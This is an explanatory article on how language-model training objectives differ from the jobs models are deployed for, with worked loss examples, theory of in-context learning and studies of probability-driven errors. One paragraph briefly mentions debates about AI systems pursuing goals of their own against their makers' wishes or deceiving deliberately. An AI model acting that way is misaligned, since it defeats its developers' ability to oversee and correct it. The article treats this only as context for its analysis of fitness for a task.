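# The gap between training objectives and deployed tasks in large language models, and how to detect it

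## What a language model is trained to do, and what a task is

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and calculates how it is likely to continue. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them to answer questions, summarise reports, translate, write software and sort through records. Developers first train a model to predict the next word of existing text, over trillions of words. They then train it further on worked examples, human ratings and problems whose answers a program can check. These exercises all differ from the job that a hospital, law firm or school later gives the model. The alignment gap is the difference between what training rewarded and what that job requires. Judging how wide it is in a particular case requires a fairly exact idea of both.

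### Tokens and the next-word exercise

A model reads and writes text in units called tokens, usually words or parts of words. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) describes the common way of choosing them. Software starts with each character as a unit, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large body of text, and adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new unit. It repeats the search until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers set. Common words end up as one token, while a rare surname is split into several.

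*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six openly published models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, lists a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens for five of the models and 64,256 for the smallest, which therefore needs more tokens for the same text. If a language rarely appears in the text used to build the vocabulary, its words are split into many short tokens, and Serrano and colleagues note that this affects how well a model handles the language. Some of the differences in a model's performance across languages therefore arise from choices made before training begins.

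In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a text. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. The training software then checks which token actually came next. Because the text itself contains the answers, nobody has to label it.

Developers call the penalty for each guess the loss. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, p, that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

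loss = −ln(p)

Suppose a sentence about the signing of the Declaration of Independence breaks off just before the year, and "1776" is a single token. A model that gives "1776" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, and 0.01 gives 4.61. The loss would be zero if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1. It has no upper limit, since each halving of the probability adds 0.69.

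The logarithm is there for a reason. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the tokens before it, and a logarithm turns that product into a sum. Over a text of N tokens,

average loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

so lowering the average loss is the same thing as making the training text more probable under the model, which is how *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective. To lower it, the training software makes small changes to the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which the largest K2-Horizon model has about 380 billion. Serrano and colleagues compare the procedure to a hiker on a dark mountainside who feels for the steepest way down, takes a careful step and feels again.

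The formula leaves out much that matters to a user. If the model gave "1776" a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22 whether the other 0.2 went to "1777" or to a word that makes no sense in that position. The formula also does not measure truth. If a web page in the collection has the date wrong, training treats the wrong date as the correct answer for that page, and a model that favours "1776" has a higher loss there than one that favours the wrong date. Most pages have the date right, so learning facts usually lowers the loss, which is part of why training on prediction helps with so many other tasks.

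After training, the same calculation produces text. Software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer version.

### What each stage of training rewards

Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to whichever token came next in the collected text. Public knowledge of how companies build the most advanced models is limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, but open projects publish some of the figures. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. A pretrained model has absorbed a great deal but "can do almost nothing with it on command", according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training.

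The model is next trained on instruction examples, each of which pairs a request with a good answer. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but it is summed only over the tokens of the answer, so this stage rewards the model for assigning each of those tokens a high probability given the request. This teaches the model to respond to a question with an answer, whereas a pretrained model might continue with more questions.

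Human ratings affect training less directly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Forty contractors wrote example answers, then ranked alternative answers to the same request. The researchers used the rankings, which covered about 33,000 requests, to train a second model to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. They then adjusted the language model to produce answers that scored well with the second model, so this stage rewards answers that the raters are predicted to like. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this fits InstructGPT to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

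The last kind of training uses problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes the kinds of attempt that pass the check more probable. *What Broke & Why* states that this training cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes, so it depends on what the model learned in earlier stages.

Developers depart from this textbook order. The K2-Horizon team first trained five specialist copies of its largest model on checkable outcomes, in areas such as search and scientific reasoning, then merged them into one model. The team trained the merged model on demonstrations only afterwards, to repair weaknesses found in testing. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers who care mainly about checkable work often skip the human-preference stage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a frontier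 model in September 2026, credits the result to "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but does not give the proportions. Reinforcement learning is the general term for training by reward, whether the reward comes from raters or from a checking program. A customer who hears that a model was trained in "following instructions" learns little about what it was rewarded for.

### What counts as a task

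Serrano and colleagues define a task more fully than people usually do when they describe a job in a few words, such as "summarise this", "translate that" or "flag the urgent ones". Their definition, taken from research on language software, requires a set of realistic inputs, each paired with the output someone would want, and a repeatable, numerical way to score how close a system's output comes to the wanted one.

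Even simple tasks need a precise description. An instruction to sort names alphabetically doesn't specify how to treat the apostrophe in "O'Donnell", or what to do when half the names are in Arabic script. A description that is precise enough for one kind of input may also not work for another. A program that is good at telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones has learned how people praise films, which may not carry over to other products. For example, "runs for a long time" is praise for an electric toothbrush but may be a criticism of a film.

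Next-word prediction is a task by this definition. It is unusually convenient because any text supplies both the inputs and the wanted outputs, and hardly anyone disputes the scoring. Serrano and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a university wants software to read letters of recommendation and rate how strongly each writer supports the applicant. Real letters are confidential, and most of those on the public web are teaching examples. A single number would also lose much of what a letter says about a person. Experienced readers disagree about what a given letter implies, so it is unclear whose rating the software should reproduce. A language model will still produce a rating for any letter, and its fluency does not indicate whether anyone has settled these questions.

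Serrano and colleagues distinguish three levels of describing what such software does, and much confusion comes from mixing them up. The first is the ability people hope for, such as "understands recommendation letters". The second is a measurable version of that ability, defined by a particular set of letters, ratings by admissions staff and a measure of error. The third is the product the admissions office uses, which also has to be fast enough, easy to operate and unlikely to harm anybody. A good result on the measurable version is evidence about the hoped-for ability only to the extent that the letters and ratings represent that ability. It is evidence about the product only to the extent that the office receives similar letters and uses the ratings in a similar way.

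The product also contains more than the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. Two products that run on the same model can differ greatly in how well they do a job.

The deployed task is the level that matters to anyone deciding whether to use a tool. It is defined by the inputs the tool will actually receive, the outputs wanted, and the harm each kind of error does. The definition includes harm because errors are seldom equally serious. For example, underrating a strong applicant's letter may end an application, while overrating a weak one may take ten minutes of a committee member's time.

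### The alignment gap

Ouyang and colleagues called the pretraining objective of many language models "misaligned" because "predicting the next token on a webpage from the internet" is different from what users wanted, which was a model that would "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely". The objectives of every later training stage, such as imitating a demonstration, pleasing a rater or passing a check, also differ from doing a particular job well, though they are often much closer to it.

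*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that a developer uses for learning. It locates this gap in both the data and the loss. A gap in the data means that a cow detector trained only on images of cows in grassy fields may fail on a cow standing on sand. The paper illustrates a gap in the loss with a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. Nearly all of the driving data comes from wide, empty roads, so a model can improve its average score by predicting more exactly how people drift within a lane, while getting worse at handling rare hazards.

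Suppose two models are scored on a hospital discharge letter of 500 tokens, one of which states a dose. The first model gives a probability of 0.50 to each of the 499 ordinary tokens and 0.9 to the correct dose. The second gives 0.51 to each ordinary token and 0.001 to the correct dose. The second model's total loss is about 9.9 lower on the ordinary tokens and about 6.8 higher on the dose, so it is about 3 lower overall. The second model is therefore better by the training objective, but no hospital would want it because it is very unlikely to produce the correct dose.

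More training on the same objective does not fix this failure. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua stress that it can persist even when the learning has gone perfectly, because the fault lies in the objective the developer chose. Developers also cannot write a better objective for every use. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) observe in *Controllable AI* that requirements depend on the user, the task and the surroundings at the moment of use, which no training procedure can list in advance. The proxy and the purpose do coincide in some jobs, such as proving a precisely stated theorem when a sound proof checker does the scoring, but very few offices have such jobs.

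The worry is older than language models. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener warned that if we use a machine we cannot efficiently interrupt, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The condition about interruption is as important as the warning about purpose. A clerk who reads each draft before sending it can catch a mismatch on the first day, but an automated process that files ten thousand drafts overnight may finish before anyone notices the problem.

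Not every bad output comes from this gap. A bad output is a capability failure if the model cannot do the task, and an alignment failure if the model could do the task but produces something else. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's early programming model Codex, drew roughly this distinction. It counted a model as able if, for instance, a different prompt or a little further training brought out the ability, so the distinction can be tested. Some cases are hard to classify. For example, *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) found models that could carry out a task once someone had specified it but often failed to infer the intended task from a vague request.

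The word "alignment" is also used in debates about whether AI systems might pursue goals of their own against their makers' wishes. The gap described above concerns whether a model is fit for a job, and it can exist without such goals, as it did in Wiener's bottle factory. The Codex paper called it unclear how far "intent" applies to such models, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that optimising an incomplete criterion can produce failures without deliberate deception. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) split capable models' errors into a part that recurs across runs and a part that varies randomly between them. The random share grew as the models spent longer reasoning and acting, which looks more like an unreliable machine than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That result does not settle what future systems will do, but misjudged letters are a problem for an admissions office whether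 or not the model has goals of its own.

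## How next-word training produces abilities nobody planned

Models trained to predict the next word can translate, summarise and answer questions, even when their developers never trained them specifically for those tasks. If they learned only which words tend to follow which, the alignment gap would be too wide for most practical uses. They learn more than that because of what the training text contains.

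### Tasks as text to be continued

A developer who wanted translation software used to collect sentences together with their translations and train a program on the pairs. Parliaments were a good source. Canada's publishes its proceedings in English and French, and Serrano and colleagues note that translation software for languages without such records improved more slowly. A program of this kind has one job, so its input never has to state what the job is. A general program needs the task as part of its input. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, OpenAI's 2019 paper on its model GPT-2, express the difference as a change in the probability a system has to estimate, where the vertical bar means "given":

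single-purpose system: p(output | input)

general system: p(output | input, task)

A single string of text can contain an instruction, an input and an output, such as "translate to French", an English sentence and its French translation. A next-word predictor already estimates how text continues, so someone who wants a translation can write the instruction and the English sentence and let the model continue.

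This works only if the training text contains phrases followed by their translations, and web pages contain many of these by accident. Radford and colleagues give examples from their own collection. In one, a speaker who dislikes the word "perfume" says the French "parfum" is somewhat better. Another quotes the notice "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" and translates it as "Patented without government warranty".

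Suppose a model has to predict the four English words that follow that French notice. A model that has learned nothing about French might give each word a probability of 0.001, for a total loss of 27.6. A model that links "brevet" with patents and "sans" with "without" might give each a probability of 0.3, for a total loss of 4.8. Training lowers the loss, so it strengthens those links. The links also lower the loss on other pages where French and English appear side by side, which gives them an advantage over memorising each page separately.

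Radford and colleagues also argue that next-word training can, in principle, teach a model to translate. Training on labelled translations uses the same loss as pretraining, but adds it up over only the translated words. A model that predicted every token as well as possible would therefore predict the translated words as well as possible too, although no real model gets that far. In the team's small trials, sufficiently large models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit training.

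A real model also learns simpler cues where these are enough to lower the loss. For example, GPT-2 often answered a "who" question about a document with some name from the text, which is frequently right and requires very little information from the text.

### From labelled examples to a plain request

The idea of stating a task in words predates large language models. *The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) rewrote ten existing tasks so that each item had a question, a context and an answer. For translation, the question asked for the translation from English to German and the context was the English sentence. One network learned all ten tasks, but it needed labelled examples of each, including nearly 197,000 translation pairs. The best jointly trained version also scored lower on translation than the network trained on translation alone, with 13.7 compared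 with 25.5 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 without labelled examples, on about 8 million web pages collected by following links that users of the discussion site Reddit had rated well. According to OpenAI's announcement of the model, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the variety of these pages meant that next-word training contained "naturally occurring demonstrations of many tasks". OpenAI had removed non-English pages, and a later check found only about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text, but GPT-2 could still translate a little. From French to English it scored 11.5, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. From English to French it scored 5, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent.

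GPT-2 also summarized poorly. Radford and colleagues prompted it to summarize news articles by adding "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read") after each one. The score fell by 6.4 points without this hint, so the hint did prompt the model to summarize, but the summaries still barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. The paper called such performance "still far from use-able".

A year later OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters to GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested it in three settings. The zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, the one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and the few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100. Researchers use the term "in-context learning" for the improvement that comes from these examples, without any change to the model's parameters. On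 a set of trivia questions GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several, which matched or beat systems trained specifically for such questions and tested under the same conditions. It still did poorly at some tasks, such as judging whether one statement follows from another.

These scores are out of date, and later training on instructions has made a request without examples enough for most everyday tasks. But Brown and colleagues left open whether a model can learn a new task from the examples in its prompt or only recognise one from its training. This still matters for unusual tasks, because if the model only recognises tasks, examples will not help with one unlike anything in the training text.

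### When a task can be restated as sentence completion

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) proved a link between good next-word prediction and text classification. For example, to classify a film review as favourable or unfavourable, one can add "This movie is" to the end and look at the probabilities the model gives to "good", "interesting", "bad" and "boring" as the next word. A simple rule multiplies each probability by a weight, positive for words of praise and negative for words of complaint, and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, the rule classifies the review as favourable.

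The theorem limits how badly the best rule of this kind can do with a real, imperfect model:

task loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε / γ)

The task loss is the average penalty for wrong or hesitant classifications. The other symbols stand for these quantities:

- τ (tau) is the task loss that such a rule could reach with the true next-word probabilities. It is small only if the task really can be restated as sentence completion.
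- B limits the size of the weights. A rule needs large weights when the telling words seldom come next, which is why adding "This movie is" helps.
- ε (epsilon) is the excess loss, meaning how far the model's average prediction loss lies above the lowest achievable value.
- γ (gamma) is roughly the share of the training text that consists of texts like those in the task.

The proof has three steps. First, errors in the model's probabilities shift the rule's total, and the extra task loss is at most the square root of the average squared shift. Second, the average squared shift on the task's texts is at most 1/γ times the average over all training text, since in the worst case every error falls on the task. Third, by Pinsker's inequality, the squared shift on any text is at most 2B² times the excess loss on that text. Together these give the formula. Because of the square root, the excess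 loss must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the second term.

Saunshi and colleagues tested the completion idea on a small version of GPT-2. A rule that used the probabilities of at most 30 chosen words classified sentences from film reviews with 82.6% accuracy, or 85.4% with a prompt added. Retraining the whole model for the task gave 91.4% without the prompt and 92.3% with it. Next-word probabilities alone therefore gave most of the achievable accuracy.

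The theorem covers classification, so it doesn't explain how a model writes a translation. It also requires labelled examples to set the weights, whereas GPT-3 needed none. Finally, it assumes a low excess loss without explaining why training achieves one.

### Examples in a prompt as evidence

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, tried to explain why examples in a prompt help. They started from the fact that the parts of a document are related. A short biography, for example, gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such pages well, a model has to infer from the first lines what kind of page it is. They called this hidden kind, or topic, a concept.

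They apply the same inference to a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". The model's prediction is an average over all concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Suppose a tenth of all pages pair names with nationalities, and the rest are biographies that may put anything after "was". Suppose also that an example like "Albert Einstein was German" is five times as probable on the first kind of page. The odds of the first kind start at 1 to 9, and by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, each example multiplies them by five. The probability of the first kind is then 36% after one example, 74% after two and 93% after three. By that point the first kind dominates the average, and "Polish" becomes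 the likely continuation.

A real prompt differs from ordinary text, because biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the model can still infer the right concept if, for every wrong concept, the evidence in each example is larger than the error introduced by the unnatural joins between examples. They measure the evidence as the extra prediction loss from using the wrong concept instead of the right one. When this condition holds, the model's top answer approaches the best possible answer as the number of examples grows. Longer examples carry more evidence, which makes the condition easier to meet.

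The proof makes three strong assumptions: each document comes from a simple random process called a hidden Markov model, the language model has learned the distribution of documents perfectly, and the concept behind the prompt is one of those in the training data. The team also generated 1,000 artificial documents from five concepts and trained small models on them. These models learned from examples in the prompt, but they failed when all the training documents came from a single concept or when the prompts were built from five new concepts. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

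This theory explains how a model recognises familiar tasks, but not how it performs new ones. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle an unseen combination of familiar content and a familiar operation, such as copying or reordering, but their theorem does not cover this case. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later theories that relax the theorem's assumptions, including one whose upper limit on the error is inversely proportional to the prompt's length.

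The simulations produced another result that the theory cannot explain. Networks of 12 and 16 layers had the same prediction loss on new text, 1.33, and in-context accuracies of 81% and 85%, which are within each other's margin of error. A network of an older design reached 96% despite a slightly worse loss of 1.35, so prediction loss could not have been used to rank these networks on the task.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

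Prediction loss tends to fall smoothly as developers enlarge their models, and Brown and colleagues also found "relatively smooth scaling" on most tasks. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected exceptions. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Scores on three-digit arithmetic, for instance, stayed near zero over a range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

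*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traced many of these jumps to how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, the score is p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same outputs with a measure that gives partial credit, the jumps largely disappeared.

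A small experiment supports the idea that a model can change gradually before its score jumps. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a tiny network on addition in which totals wrap round to zero, as hours do on a clock. The network first memorised the training sums and failed on new ones. Much later, it became accurate on new sums within a short stretch of training. The researchers worked out the general method the network had learned and found that it had been forming gradually well before accuracy on new sums rose.

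So the critics are probably right about many of the curves, but this doesn't help users much. A payroll office can't use a total with four of its five digits right, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters to it, and that score can stay close to zero until shortly before the tool becomes useful. A smooth measure also can't give any warning unless somebody thinks to test that particular task.

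### Evidence for more than copying

Some critics hold that these models only recombine surface patterns in text, a view often summed up as "stochastic parrot", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. If that were all the models did, they would fail at a task with no close precedent in the training text.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. The model saw only lists of moves, never a board, but the researchers could read the position of the discs from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to match. The model had therefore learned something about the game that produces the lists, not just patterns in the lists themselves. Othello has exact rules and very few objects, however, so the result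 is better evidence that such learning is possible than that it is common.

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested full-sized language models on invented languages whose correct sentences look nothing like ordinary text. They described the languages to the models but gave no example outputs. They used GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen, counting Qwen as two models because they ran it with and without step-by-step "thinking". Each of the five models produced 50 outputs for each of seven rules.

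The first group of rules concerned pairs of letters that are rare in English, such as "qw". One prompt asked for an ordinary story. A second listed the letter pairs but still asked for an ordinary English story. A third asked for a story in a new language built from the same pairs. If models only repeat what is in the prompt, the second and third prompts should give similar results. The table shows the median share of rare pairs in the stories after the team cleaned the outputs.

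| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, English requested | Pairs as a new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen, with thinking | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |

Echoing has some effect, since the middle column is above zero, but it is tiny beside the effect of the instruction.

A second group of rules required the models to add an irrelevant verb next to every main verb and to give the added verb the ending "-qw". One version also required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning to the main verb. Neighbouring verbs in English usually have related meanings, so this goes against the pattern in the training text. All five models still produced less closely related pairs when the prompt included this requirement.

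The hardest rules involved translation between two invented languages, with about 15 conditions to satisfy at once. For example, the ending "-qw" marked the past tense in one language and the future in the other. All the models came closer to the correct answer than random strings, and Qwen sometimes matched the answer key exactly. In a still harder version, the answer consisted mainly of digits and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Qwen with thinking had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had 0.

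Memorisation is an unlikely explanation. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training collections for 19 distinctive strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one of the strings, and it appeared in unrelated contexts.

The experiments are good evidence that some models can follow a described rule even when it conflicts with the patterns of familiar text. They are weaker evidence about the effects of next-word training on its own. Llama was the only model close to a pure next-word predictor, and it had the weakest results. In the story test, its use of the letter pairs as a language was statistically indistinguishable from its use of them when they were only listed. The story prompts also differed in more than the role of the letter pairs, and outputs alone don't show how a model produced them. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, so their failures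 tell us little about what the best models can do. The steep drop on the last task suggests that the ability to follow a rule depends partly on how familiar the required output looks.

### Why a low average loss guarantees nothing for one task

The formula of Saunshi and colleagues illustrates how little a low average loss can guarantee about a particular task. In a very favourable case, τ is zero, B is 1 and the excess loss is only 0.01. If all the training text resembled the task, γ would be 1 and the task loss could be at most 0.14. That is a useful guarantee, because a rule that ignores the text has a loss of 1 on one of the standard penalties the theorem allows. If only a thousandth of the training text resembles the task, the limit rises to 4.5, which is higher than the loss from ignoring the text. The limit is so high because the model's whole excess loss could fall on that thousandth,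 at 1,000 times the average rate, while its predictions everywhere else were perfect.

Saunshi and colleagues expect errors to be spread more evenly in practice, and a model may well be good at a rare task, but we cannot tell from the average loss whether it is. A hospital's discharge letters, for example, are confidential and probably make up far less than a thousandth of any training collection. If the collection contains nothing like them, the theorem sets no limit on the model's error on them.

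Developers could in theory solve this problem by testing every task separately, but they would need a list of tasks. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, it listed writing assistants, better dialogue systems, translation and speech recognition as good uses for such models. It did not list programming, which is now one of the main uses, and it allowed for malicious applications "we can't yet anticipate". Knowing the training data is not enough to predict a model's abilities either. The OpenAI team tried to remove French pages from one model's training data, but the model could still translate some French. The first person to try a model on a particular kind of document is therefore often the customer, who at least has the documents and knows what harm a mistake could do.

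## Errors that come from favouring probable text

A customer who tries a model on a new kind of document can use its training task to predict roughly where errors will be. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) built a method on this idea in *Embers of Autoregression*. They ask what problem a system developed to solve, then predict which other tasks it will do badly. Some biologists similarly trace lower back pain in humans to walking on two legs with a skeleton whose basic plan evolved for four.

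Language models are first trained to predict the next word of internet text, which researchers call autoregression. McCoy and colleagues expected this training to affect a model's work even on tasks where probability should not matter, such as reversing a list of words. They left the later stages of training out of their analysis, reasoning that next-word training makes up far more of the process.

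### Why probability counts when only one answer is right

The main prediction follows from Bayes' rule. For a model that has to answer a question, the rule gives

p(answer | question) = p(question | answer) × p(answer) / p(question)

The term p(question) is the same for every candidate answer, so the most probable answer is the one with the largest product p(question | answer) × p(answer). Here p(question | answer) measures how well a candidate fits the question, and p(answer) is how probable the candidate is as text, regardless of the question.

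A model can choose a wrong answer that sounds natural over a right answer that sounds odd, even when a question has only one right answer. Every wrong answer then has a fit of exactly zero, so how natural it sounds should not matter. But the model learns its estimates of fit from examples, and those estimates are seldom exactly zero.

McCoy and colleagues used shift ciphers as their main example. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "chanted" becomes "punagrq" and "changed" becomes "punatrq", which differs by one letter. Moving each letter back 13 places recovers the original word. One test message decoded to "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons". GPT-4 gave the same sentence but with "changed" instead of "chanted".

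Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that "changed" is 100 times as probable as "chanted" at that point in an English sentence. Suppose also that the model is fairly good at the cipher. It gives the coded word "punagrq" a probability of 0.9 if the original was "chanted" and 0.02 if it was "changed", although the second value should be zero. Multiplying by the relative probabilities of the two words gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.02 × 100 = 2 for "changed", so the model gives the wrong word a probability of 69%. If the second value were 0.001 instead of 0.02, the wrong word would get only 10%.

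Now suppose the original word was "changed", and the model is exactly as good at the cipher as before. The products are 90 for the right word and 0.02 for the wrong one, so the model is almost certain to be correct. The same decoding skill gives nearly perfect results on ordinary sentences and poor results on odd ones.

McCoy and colleagues argue that a system trained to find probable continuations will tend to behave as if it worked through this calculation, though they do not assume that it does. They draw two further predictions from the formula. Models should do worse on rare tasks, because they have seen few examples and their estimates of fit are less exact. The probability of the input should matter less than that of the answer, since models often cope with unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones.

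### What the tests on GPT-4 found

To vary the probability of the answer, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a second set by swapping in words that were grammatical but unlikely, and a third by shuffling the words of the second. The decoding rule was the same for all three. An expanded version of the study, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (PNAS, 2024), covered five models and 11 tasks. The results are now dated, but the effects were large. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. It reversed a sequence of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it was not. Its accuracy at swapping "a", "an" or "the" with the preceding word fell from 83% to 2%.

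The models' errors favoured probable text, as predicted. When McCoy and colleagues changed one word of an ordinary sentence to an unlikely one, such as "chanted", GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restored the ordinary sentence more often than they gave the correct one. The effect appeared even in counting. GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one list but also answered 30 for a list of 29, and 30 is much more common in text than 29.

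For rare tasks, the clearest comparison is between decoding text whose letters have been shifted 13 places in the alphabet and text shifted 12 places. People on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide puzzle answers, and it is over 100 times as common online as a shift of 12, which is no harder to decode. GPT-4 perfectly decoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when it was shifted by 13. When the same sentence was shifted by 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on this and other pairs of tasks.

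| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | shift of 13: at least 50% | shift of 12: under 3% |
| Form an acronym | from first letters: 76% | from second letters: 3% |
| Sort words | alphabetically: 80% | in reverse: 32% |
| Apply a formula | Celsius to Fahrenheit, (9/5)x + 32: 33% | (7/5)x + 31: 0% |

Difficulty does not explain the pattern well. When decoding shift ciphers, GPT-4 scored 82% on a shift of 1 and 76% on a shift of 3, but 2% on a shift of 2. Many texts about ciphers mention a shift of 3 because Julius Caesar used it. As a check, McCoy and colleagues also had models sort numbers. Texts mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending. Frequency doesn't explain everything, since GPT-4 did worse on a shift of 13, the most common shift, than on shifts of 1 and 3. Claude 3 also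 decoded some rare shifts well.

When a model could decode little of a message, it often answered with a well-known saying. Given a coded sentence about a university professor, GPT-4 produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. This is consistent with the formula, because when all the candidate answers match the message about equally well, they differ only in their probability as text.

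The probability of the input had little or no effect on most tasks. The exception was giving the birthdays of public figures, which a model cannot work out and has to learn from its training data. Models are also prone to inventing facts when they answer such questions.

### Models that reason before answering

GPT-4 answered these questions directly. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, had further training in working through a problem in steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it some of the same tests in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. Both figures are far higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is no smaller.

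The gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. For example, o1 scored 100% on first-letter acronyms and 99.9% on second-letter ones. The gap returned when the researchers made the items harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the sentences were improbable, it was better at decoding a shift cipher with a shift of 13 than one with a shift of 12.

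The number of tokens o1 produced before answering gave a second measure of difficulty. On all four tasks that varied the probability of the right answer, o1 used more tokens when that answer was improbable. It also used far more on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, although it got nearly all of both right. For Pig Latin, formulas and sorting, it used about the same number on the common and rare versions of each task.

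Reasoning in steps doesn't remove the influence of probability, because the model also generates the steps as text. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) studied step-by-step decoding of shift ciphers. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, as expected if each step risks an error. But accuracy jumped at a shift of 13 and was substantially higher when the answer was a probable word.

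Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the whole study on models from 2025 or 2026, but there are partial checks. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) had models decode seven-letter words at all 25 shifts, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, got up to 98.4% right. A model that could handle only a few well-known shifts could not score that high, so this weakness had largely gone. But all the words came from the most probable group, so the test doesn't show whether improbable answers still cause errors.

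*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) compares answers to questions about plausible and implausible sentences of increasing complexity. At one high level of complexity, reasoning before answering raised Claude's accuracy on the easy questions by 49 points for implausible sentences and 14 points for plausible ones. Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on the plausible sentences. So reasoning may narrow the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences in one model and widen it in another, and a customer can't assume that a "reasoning" model has no such gap.

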